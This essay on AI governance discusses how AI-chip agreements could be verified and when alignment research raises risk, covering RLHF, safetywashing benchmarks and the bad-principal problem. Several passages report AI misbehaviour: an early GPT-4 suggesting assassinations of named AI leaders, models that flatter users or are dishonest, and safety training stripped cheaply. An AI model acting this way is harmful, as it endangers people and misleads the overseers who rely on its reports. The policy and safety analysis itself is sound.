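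Counting industrial chips is much less intrusive. Baker and colleagues consider only rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which exempts laptops and small companies. But this exemption may not last, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If a dangerous model took 10,000 chips today and the number halved every year, it would take about 300 in five years. Governments would then have to monitor many more people or accept that they couldn't prevent violations. Baker and colleagues expect that societies will eventually have to rely on defenses and that verification can give them time to prepare.

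Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether someone could design surveillance that deserves Bostrom's verdict. What he calls "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while protecting people's liberties at least as well as they are protected today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards elsewhere.

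Nielsen is encouraged by how little has been tried to prevent the misuse of surveillance. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and their operators have rarely shared the work with organizations that have different motives. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, but that technology companies seem to have done much less harm with such information than he would have predicted in 2000.

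He doesn't offer a design. One of his remedies is competition, but he also calls surveillance a natural monopoly, so it's hard to see where competitors would come from. Dividing the work is more promising. For example, one organization could store the data while another decides who may search it.

### What is ready now, and how much it reveals

Baker and colleagues judge that the methods closest to ready are those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Big AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 50 people know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With five people, it falls to about 10%. A government could therefore reduce the chance of a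 report by restricting the secret to a few loyal staff, which would be easier if AI did more of the engineering.

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. They are more hopeful about monitoring existing chips by attaching a secure processor to them, and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

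Remote location checks are further along. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States could run them at a significant but feasible cost. The checks would give inspectors leads on smuggled chips, though the study also finds significant shortcomings. It is about catching smugglers, and a government that controls the data center and everyone in it would be much harder to catch.

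Physical inspection is ready to use partly because it relies on giving inspectors access rather than on technology. Unfortunately, Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that governments will resist inspections that reveal too much about their other activities, and the methods that reveal less are mostly still in development.

One is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. Two parties send encrypted data to a program that both have read in advance. The chip runs only that program and signs the result, so an inspector can test a model without seeing it, and the developer can't see the test and prepare for it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could resist a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies of this kind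 and those of its competitor AMD.

A "trusted cluster" depends more on physical security. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to test an American model. China supplies and protects the computers, so it can trust the result, while the United States controls everything that leaves the room. A thousand pass-or-fail tests would reveal at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 16 trillion bits, so the inspectors couldn't take a copy out in the test results. But even one result could be a valuable secret, such as whether the model can break into military networks.

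Fixed tests may miss a violation that nobody anticipated. A human inspector could follow up on a suspicious result but would also remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, because their operators could erase their memories afterward.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin's emergency brake on computing could work without anyone learning what the computers are doing. Each industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that lets it run only if it receives signatures from three major international bodies every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. If any of them refused to sign, every machine would stop.

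| Feature | Misuse it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All three bodies must sign | Two bodies keeping the machines running when the third objects | Any one body can stop them all |
| One body has no military ties | Militaries agreeing among themselves to continue | Governments can put pressure on that body |
| The same signatures work for every machine | Switching off one country's machines, or exempting an army | Machines doing harmless work stop too |
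| Consumer devices are exempt | Kill switches in personal laptops | Dangerous AI that can run on consumer devices |
| Machines need new signatures every week | Extending the scheme to consumers, who would find it annoying | A dangerous system can run for up to a week after a refusal |
| Inspectors visit at random | Owners removing the lock | Hidden data centers |

Requiring more signatures stops the machines in more real emergencies but also causes more false shutdowns. Suppose each body has a 50% chance of recognizing a real emergency and refusing to sign, and a 2% chance each year of refusing by mistake. If these chances are independent, the three-signature rule stops the machines in 87.5% of real emergencies and causes a false shutdown in about 6% of years. If two of the three signatures were enough, false shutdowns would fall to about 0.1% of years, but the machines would stop in only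 half of real emergencies.

The all-or-nothing rule is the best protection against one country using the lock as a weapon, but it works only if countries depend on locked machines about equally. Suppose 90% of one country's AI hardware has the lock and only 20% of its rival's does. A shutdown would leave the first country with 10% of its computing power and the rival with 80%. If the rival could influence any of the three bodies, it could gain a large advantage by getting that body to refuse to sign. The scheme therefore needs chipmakers everywhere to take part.

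It also relies on the secure chip. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in hardware they have already sold, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose such rules, but the danger is real. Someone who could forge or block the signatures might keep a dangerous system running or shut down everyone's machines, including hospitals'.

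Buterin admits that his scheme has gaps. It also can't show whether anyone is breaking an agreement, so governments would still need another way to decide when to use it.

### How China read the American proposals

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, and the US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that anyone could use its chips to gain remote access or control (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the regulator said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature.

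The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Earlier that year Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had told Reuters about a plan for rules that would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. A Chinese official who read this had reason to think a location check might come with a kill switch.

By August 12 Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The episode shows that a rival can treat the mere possibility of remote control as a reason to avoid a product. It isn't evidence that the chips had a backdoor, and China may also have wanted to help its own chipmakers.

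American lawmakers have since tried to separate tracking from control. Foster's Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some way of detecting diverted chips, such as audits or remote location checks. In mid-November 2026 Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring them. A Chinese buyer would want assurance that the chip doesn't contain a kill switch, which that clause doesn't provide.

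The bill could also fail at its purpose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill lists "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the chips back. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy elsewhere. The United States would then know less about where the world's AI chips are.

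### How much design can settle

How a chip-monitoring technology does on these tests depends mostly on its design. One design might let a neutral organization learn only which country a chip is in, while another might let a rival's intelligence agency learn which building it is in. Both are location checks, but only the second would be much help to someone choosing targets.

A safe design is useful in an agreement only if the other side can confirm that it is safe. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs for their sensors, and that each take apart a random sample to look for hidden additions. The choice of operator matters too. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers for location checks. China probably wouldn't accept that arrangement, though American companies might.

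Even a well-designed system offers little protection if there is no agreement to check. If talks collapse, a government can remove the sensors from its data centers, but its rival will still have the information they revealed. A funder should therefore start with secure clusters and published sensor designs, which disclose nothing until both sides decide to use them, rather than with a detailed register of every data center.

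Lie detection is an exception, because the category alone may be enough to judge it. Baker and colleagues note that a reliable lie detector would make interviews with staff much more useful for verification, but they don't recommend developing one, because of its potential for abuse. A government could use it on dissidents, and limiting the questions that inspectors may ask would not prevent that.

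## Applying the tests to alignment research

If governments could verify an agreement to slow AI down, they would presumably want to use some of the extra time for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their designers intend. This research can raise risk as well as reduce it. It can make AI more capable or easier to sell, which brings more powerful systems sooner, and it can make AI obey someone who wants to do harm.

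The capabilities externality of safety research is the extent to which the research also makes AI systems more capable in general. Researchers disagree about how to measure it and how much to accept.

### Training on human feedback

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

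*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that RLHF can make a model better at summarizing text and more likely to decline harmful requests. OpenAI gave GPT-4 one round of RLHF to make it helpful and a later round to make it harmless. Between the rounds, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Both rounds used the same method but rewarded different behavior, so a funder needs to know what a project will train a model to do.

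RLHF also helped make AI popular. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and in *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) credits RLHF with a crucial role in the launch of ChatGPT, whose success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Paul Christiano, who developed the method, defends his work on it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), but warns against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

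In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. Another participant doubted that RLHF research had made so much difference, because the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. If that had taken the team another six months, the earlier research only brought the investment forward by six months.

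Alignment research can speed up AI in other ways. One group of researchers wrote that their work on helping models handle longer texts "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Guest and colleagues expect such accidental insights to matter little, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. Warnings about AI can also attract people to the field. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were founded partly out of concern about AI's risks.

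### When a safer system is worse for society

Alignment research can also make a system just safe enough for a company to release. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth $50 billion to society as a whole. A catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and society $5 trillion. A self-interested developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society benefits only if the chance is below 1%.

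| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No change |
| 10% | Yes | $450 billion loss |
| 0.5% | Yes | $25 billion gain |

Research that reduces a system's chance of causing harm from 30% to 10% leaves society worse off if the developer would have withheld the system at 30% but releases it at 10%. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar argument, but predicts that the problem will be smaller if safety fails gradually rather than all at once.

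The loss arises because the developer's interests differ from society's, so a funder can't remove it by choosing better research. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block the release at 10%, and the same research would then be a step toward 0.5%.

### The ratio test and Soares's counterexample

Since most alignment research also advances AI capabilities to some degree, one proposal is to judge a project by the ratio of how much it improves the chance of a good outcome to how much it speeds up AI. People who apply this test to RLHF often complain that its ratio is too low, because it helps a lot with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell a product but much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligent AI from killing everyone.

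Guest and colleagues similarly advise governments and foundations to start with the work that reduces large-scale risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness. Companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness, so public money spent on it may only replace theirs. Promising candidates include detecting unusual behavior in AI systems and deliberately building small models with alignment failures to study them.

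Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has a counterexample to the idea that a good ratio is enough. Suppose alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that different people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run in parallel, but extra staff can't shorten any of them, because each step depends on the one before.

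If dangerous AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. The chains take 25 years, and 180 people could do the 900 person-years of work in five.

Now suppose that a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work at once, but brings dangerous AI two years closer. It has done 90% of the research for a small loss of time, which looks like an excellent ratio. But the chains now have only 24 years, so by the time dangerous AI arrives, researchers have completed

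900 + (4 × 24) = 996 person-years.

They have done 99.6% of the work, and alignment is still unsolved. The project used up time they couldn't replace while saving labor they could have found later.

The result depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose dangerous AI is 40 years away and only 20 people are available for the 900 person-years of parallel work. They would need 45 years, so they would fail without help. A project that did 500 of those person-years would leave them 20 years of work, and they could then succeed even if the project brought dangerous AI two years closer.

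A funder therefore needs to ask how much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Soares thinks theoretical work often does, because researchers may need to replace their basic concepts several times, while more people can work in parallel on studying how existing models behave. For this reason, he is more willing to accept a capabilities externality from theory. His numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how long the real sequences are.

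Faster AI progress might also help with alignment. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* points out that researchers can study alignment better now than before the rise of deep learning, because they can experiment on language models. But this doesn't show that they should hurry to build the next generation of models. They could do other work until those models arrive, and then experiment on them.

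### Whether to avoid every externality

A researcher persuaded by Soares might avoid any work that makes AI more useful. The usual reply is that this would sacrifice a lot of safety for a small delay. One rough estimate is for a scenario in which a tenth of AI researchers work on safety and ignore externalities. Even if that many extra people worked directly on capabilities, they might speed up progress by only about 3%, partly because computing power also limits progress. Safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities, so their effect should be below 1%.

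If dangerous AI is ten years away, a 1% speed-up brings it about five weeks closer. In Soares's 26-year example, the same speed-up takes away about three months, which still leaves enough time to finish the chains. Avoiding such a small speed-up would not justify giving up the work of a tenth of the field.

But this estimate is an average, and most of the acceleration may come from a few inventions, such as RLHF, which a small group developed. Researchers also have an obvious interest in believing their work does more good than harm. Some people therefore want safety researchers to minimize the harmful side effects of their work, even if the ratio of benefit to harm would be a better standard in theory.

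When alignment researchers discuss effects on capabilities, they usually mean general ability, not commercial value. Training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures can make it more valuable to a customer while slightly lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones. A rule against increasing commercial value would forbid that work, but a rule against increasing general ability would allow it. The second rule is more sensible, and people can check compliance by testing models.

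### What "safetywashing" measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They worried that developers could build a bigger model, get higher safety scores, and advertise the result as safety research.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. That single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capabilities also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

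A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer behavior.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
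| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore correlated with general ability at least as strongly as a typical capabilities benchmark does. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to flatter the user.

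Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety measure. The test's designers had included that part only for comparison, and its correlation with capabilities was 0.77.

These figures describe models available in 2024, and developers have since changed their training methods. They are good evidence that a rising safety score didn't by itself show progress on safety, but the study compared models, not research methods, so it doesn't show that research using those benchmarks was useless.

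Suppose three increasingly capable models score 50, 60 and 70 on a safety test. A new training method then raises each score by 15 points without making any model more capable. The correlation between safety scores and capabilities is still perfect, even though the method improved only safety.

The Brier score, one of the study's own examples, has the same problem. It measures how close probability estimates are to actual outcomes, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was about 0.96. It is therefore a poor way to decide which model's confidence best reflects the limits of its knowledge. But Ren and colleagues accept that it can be useful for comparing techniques on a single model.

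A low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. A negative correlation may be the most useful result for a funder, because it suggests a problem that companies won't solve just by building more capable models.

To measure a project's externality, researchers should apply its method to one model and record how both safety and general ability change. This would still miss any effect on investment, and critics of RLHF complained mainly about its effect on investment.

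If the externality is large, the researchers can still choose whom to tell. Guest and colleagues suggest sometimes sharing such findings only with people working on safeguards, but note that secrecy makes it harder for others to check and build on the research. Limited sharing is worth considering for a new training method that would make any model more capable, but it makes little sense for a test that reveals flattery, because the test is more useful if everyone can run it.

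### The 2026 debate over abilities that help alignment

Some researchers want to increase particular AI capabilities. *AI for AI safety* describes how AI systems already help with alignment research, for example by checking other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. These systems could do much more if they were better at the conceptual and philosophical parts of that research.

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out a plan of this kind in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They expect that people will eventually have to let AI do nearly all the work of making its successors safe, and they think handing this work to less capable systems would be safer. Those systems would need to be trustworthy and good at conceptual reasoning, so developers should try to improve that reasoning without increasing general ability too much. Forethought's *International AI projects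 should promote differential AI development* similarly suggests that an international AI project should selectively speed up helpful capabilities.

In 2026, critics on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to this approach. AI systems are bad at alignment research partly because they reason poorly about messy questions with no answer key. This weakness also makes them worse at inventing new kinds of AI, so reducing it might speed up both kinds of research. Asking a model to "think step by step" once looked like a minor way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

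The critics also doubted that skill was the main obstacle. People would still have to trust the AI's research, and existing models can be dishonest or tell users what they want to hear. A more skillful model with those faults might make mistakes that are more convincing.

Supporters replied that training on a narrow subject often doesn't improve much else. Someone could teach a model to speak Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making it better at arguing in English. Companies are already spending huge sums to make AI good at AI research, so a small accidental contribution to that work would hardly matter. One supporter was more worried about skills companies aren't trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the systems people use to control AI.

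It is possible for AI to arrive sooner and for more alignment research to get done anyway. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and researchers complete 100 units of alignment work a year. Better AI assistance raises this to 130, but also shortens the five years by 4%, to 4.8. The total rises from 500 units to

130 × 4.8 = 624.

The total would fall only if the assistance brought dangerous AI forward by more than about 14 months. But a diplomat negotiating an AI treaty might get little help from better conceptual reasoning and would still lose two and a half months. The critics raised this objection too, and it applies even if the plan works well for alignment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for automated alignment research but also for slowing capabilities, because safety progress takes time.

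Much of the dispute depends on how far the training transfers. A developer could test this by training a model on philosophical arguments, then measuring its performance in both philosophy and AI research. One critic said that clear examples of narrow improvement would change their mind.

Until there are more such results, a funder should prefer a collection of philosophical arguments, or a test of philosophical skill, to a new general training technique. Other developers could easily apply the technique to any subject, while the collection is mostly useful for philosophy.

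### When the AI obeys the wrong person

An AI system can be well aligned with someone who wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem"; the principal is the person or organization whose intentions the system follows. A totalitarian government, for example, could use aligned AI to watch its citizens.

Alignment can help such a government by making its AI more useful and less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government itself. If the government would have used unreliable AI anyway, alignment research at least reduces accidents. If it was holding back from using AI because it didn't trust it, the research removes a reason to hold back.

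The research has a different effect when the person who wants to misuse the AI isn't the principal. If a customer asks a company's chatbot for help with a biological weapon, a model aligned with the company's intentions should refuse. But this protection depends on the company keeping control of the model. Anyone with a copy could become its new principal by removing its safety training, and Guest and colleagues cite evidence that most of a language model's safety training could be removed for a few hundred dollars.

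Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues more generally that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. Obedient AI can help its user build unsafe AI. Tools for seeing inside a model help developers improve it, and truthful AI will give true answers to someone with a dangerous project. Critch wants researchers to work out who will receive their results and how those people will use them.

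That is good advice, but it is hard to follow for published research, which anyone can use. A funder can ask the narrower question of whether a result would help a bad principal much more than the methods that principal already has. A better way to make AI follow orders might help that much. A way for outside inspectors to detect a hidden loyalty probably wouldn't, and it could make a bad principal easier to catch.

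Casper lists four conditions that the people in charge of very powerful AI would have to meet. They must succeed at alignment, have good intentions, remain stable, and keep others from building dangerous AI. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance that all four held would be about 41%. Guaranteeing successful alignment would raise this only to about 51%.

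### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Nielsen had already questioned whether differential technology development was a useful category. In his 2025 essay he argues that much alignment research has probably increased the danger from superintelligent AI. He says the most important factor is how much destructive power the technology gives to anyone, whether or not people remain in control of it. Alignment makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments, so companies build powerful systems sooner. Armies and criminals can then develop versions without the same restrictions.

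Nielsen doesn't want unaligned AI. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. Swimmers need strong arms, but they will swim badly if they train nothing else. He also considers most alignment research "market-supplied safety", which companies will fund because it improves their products. He would rather additional people and money go to governance, defenses, or slowing AI down.

Suppose companies spend $1 billion a year on alignment, while all funders combined spend $50 million a year on defenses against AI misuse (both figures are invented). A $10 million grant would increase spending on alignment by 1% or spending on misuse defenses by 20%. The grant would probably do more good if spent on misuse defenses, unless money is much less effective there.

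Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, replied that alignment would be the goal after all if a single superintelligent system came to dominate the world, because almost everything would then depend on the system's objectives. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and that companies would still supply plenty of it. He acknowledged that alignment research may have made such a system less likely while bringing it closer.

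A commenter on *ASI existential risk* objects that the defenses Nielsen prefers can only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting protection. This is a good reason to keep working on alignment, but it assumes that whoever controls the superintelligence will use it to protect everyone. Another objection is that AI could kill people without inventing a new weapon if it already ran their infrastructure and many systems turned against them together, and defenses against new weapons wouldn't prevent that.

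Nielsen's argument is most convincing for work that makes today's products more pleasant to use. It is weaker for research on problems that don't yet affect sales. Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect these problems because the companies are racing competitors, because progress is hard to measure, and because other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A funder can agree with Nielsen about the safety work that the market supplies and still fund research that it doesn't.

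Nielsen suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. For example, one interpretability grant might pay a company to find out why its coding assistant makes mistakes, which the company would probably do anyway. Another might pay a university group to develop ways for regulators to detect deception in any company's model. Both are alignment research, but the second gives people outside the companies a better reason to block a dangerous release.
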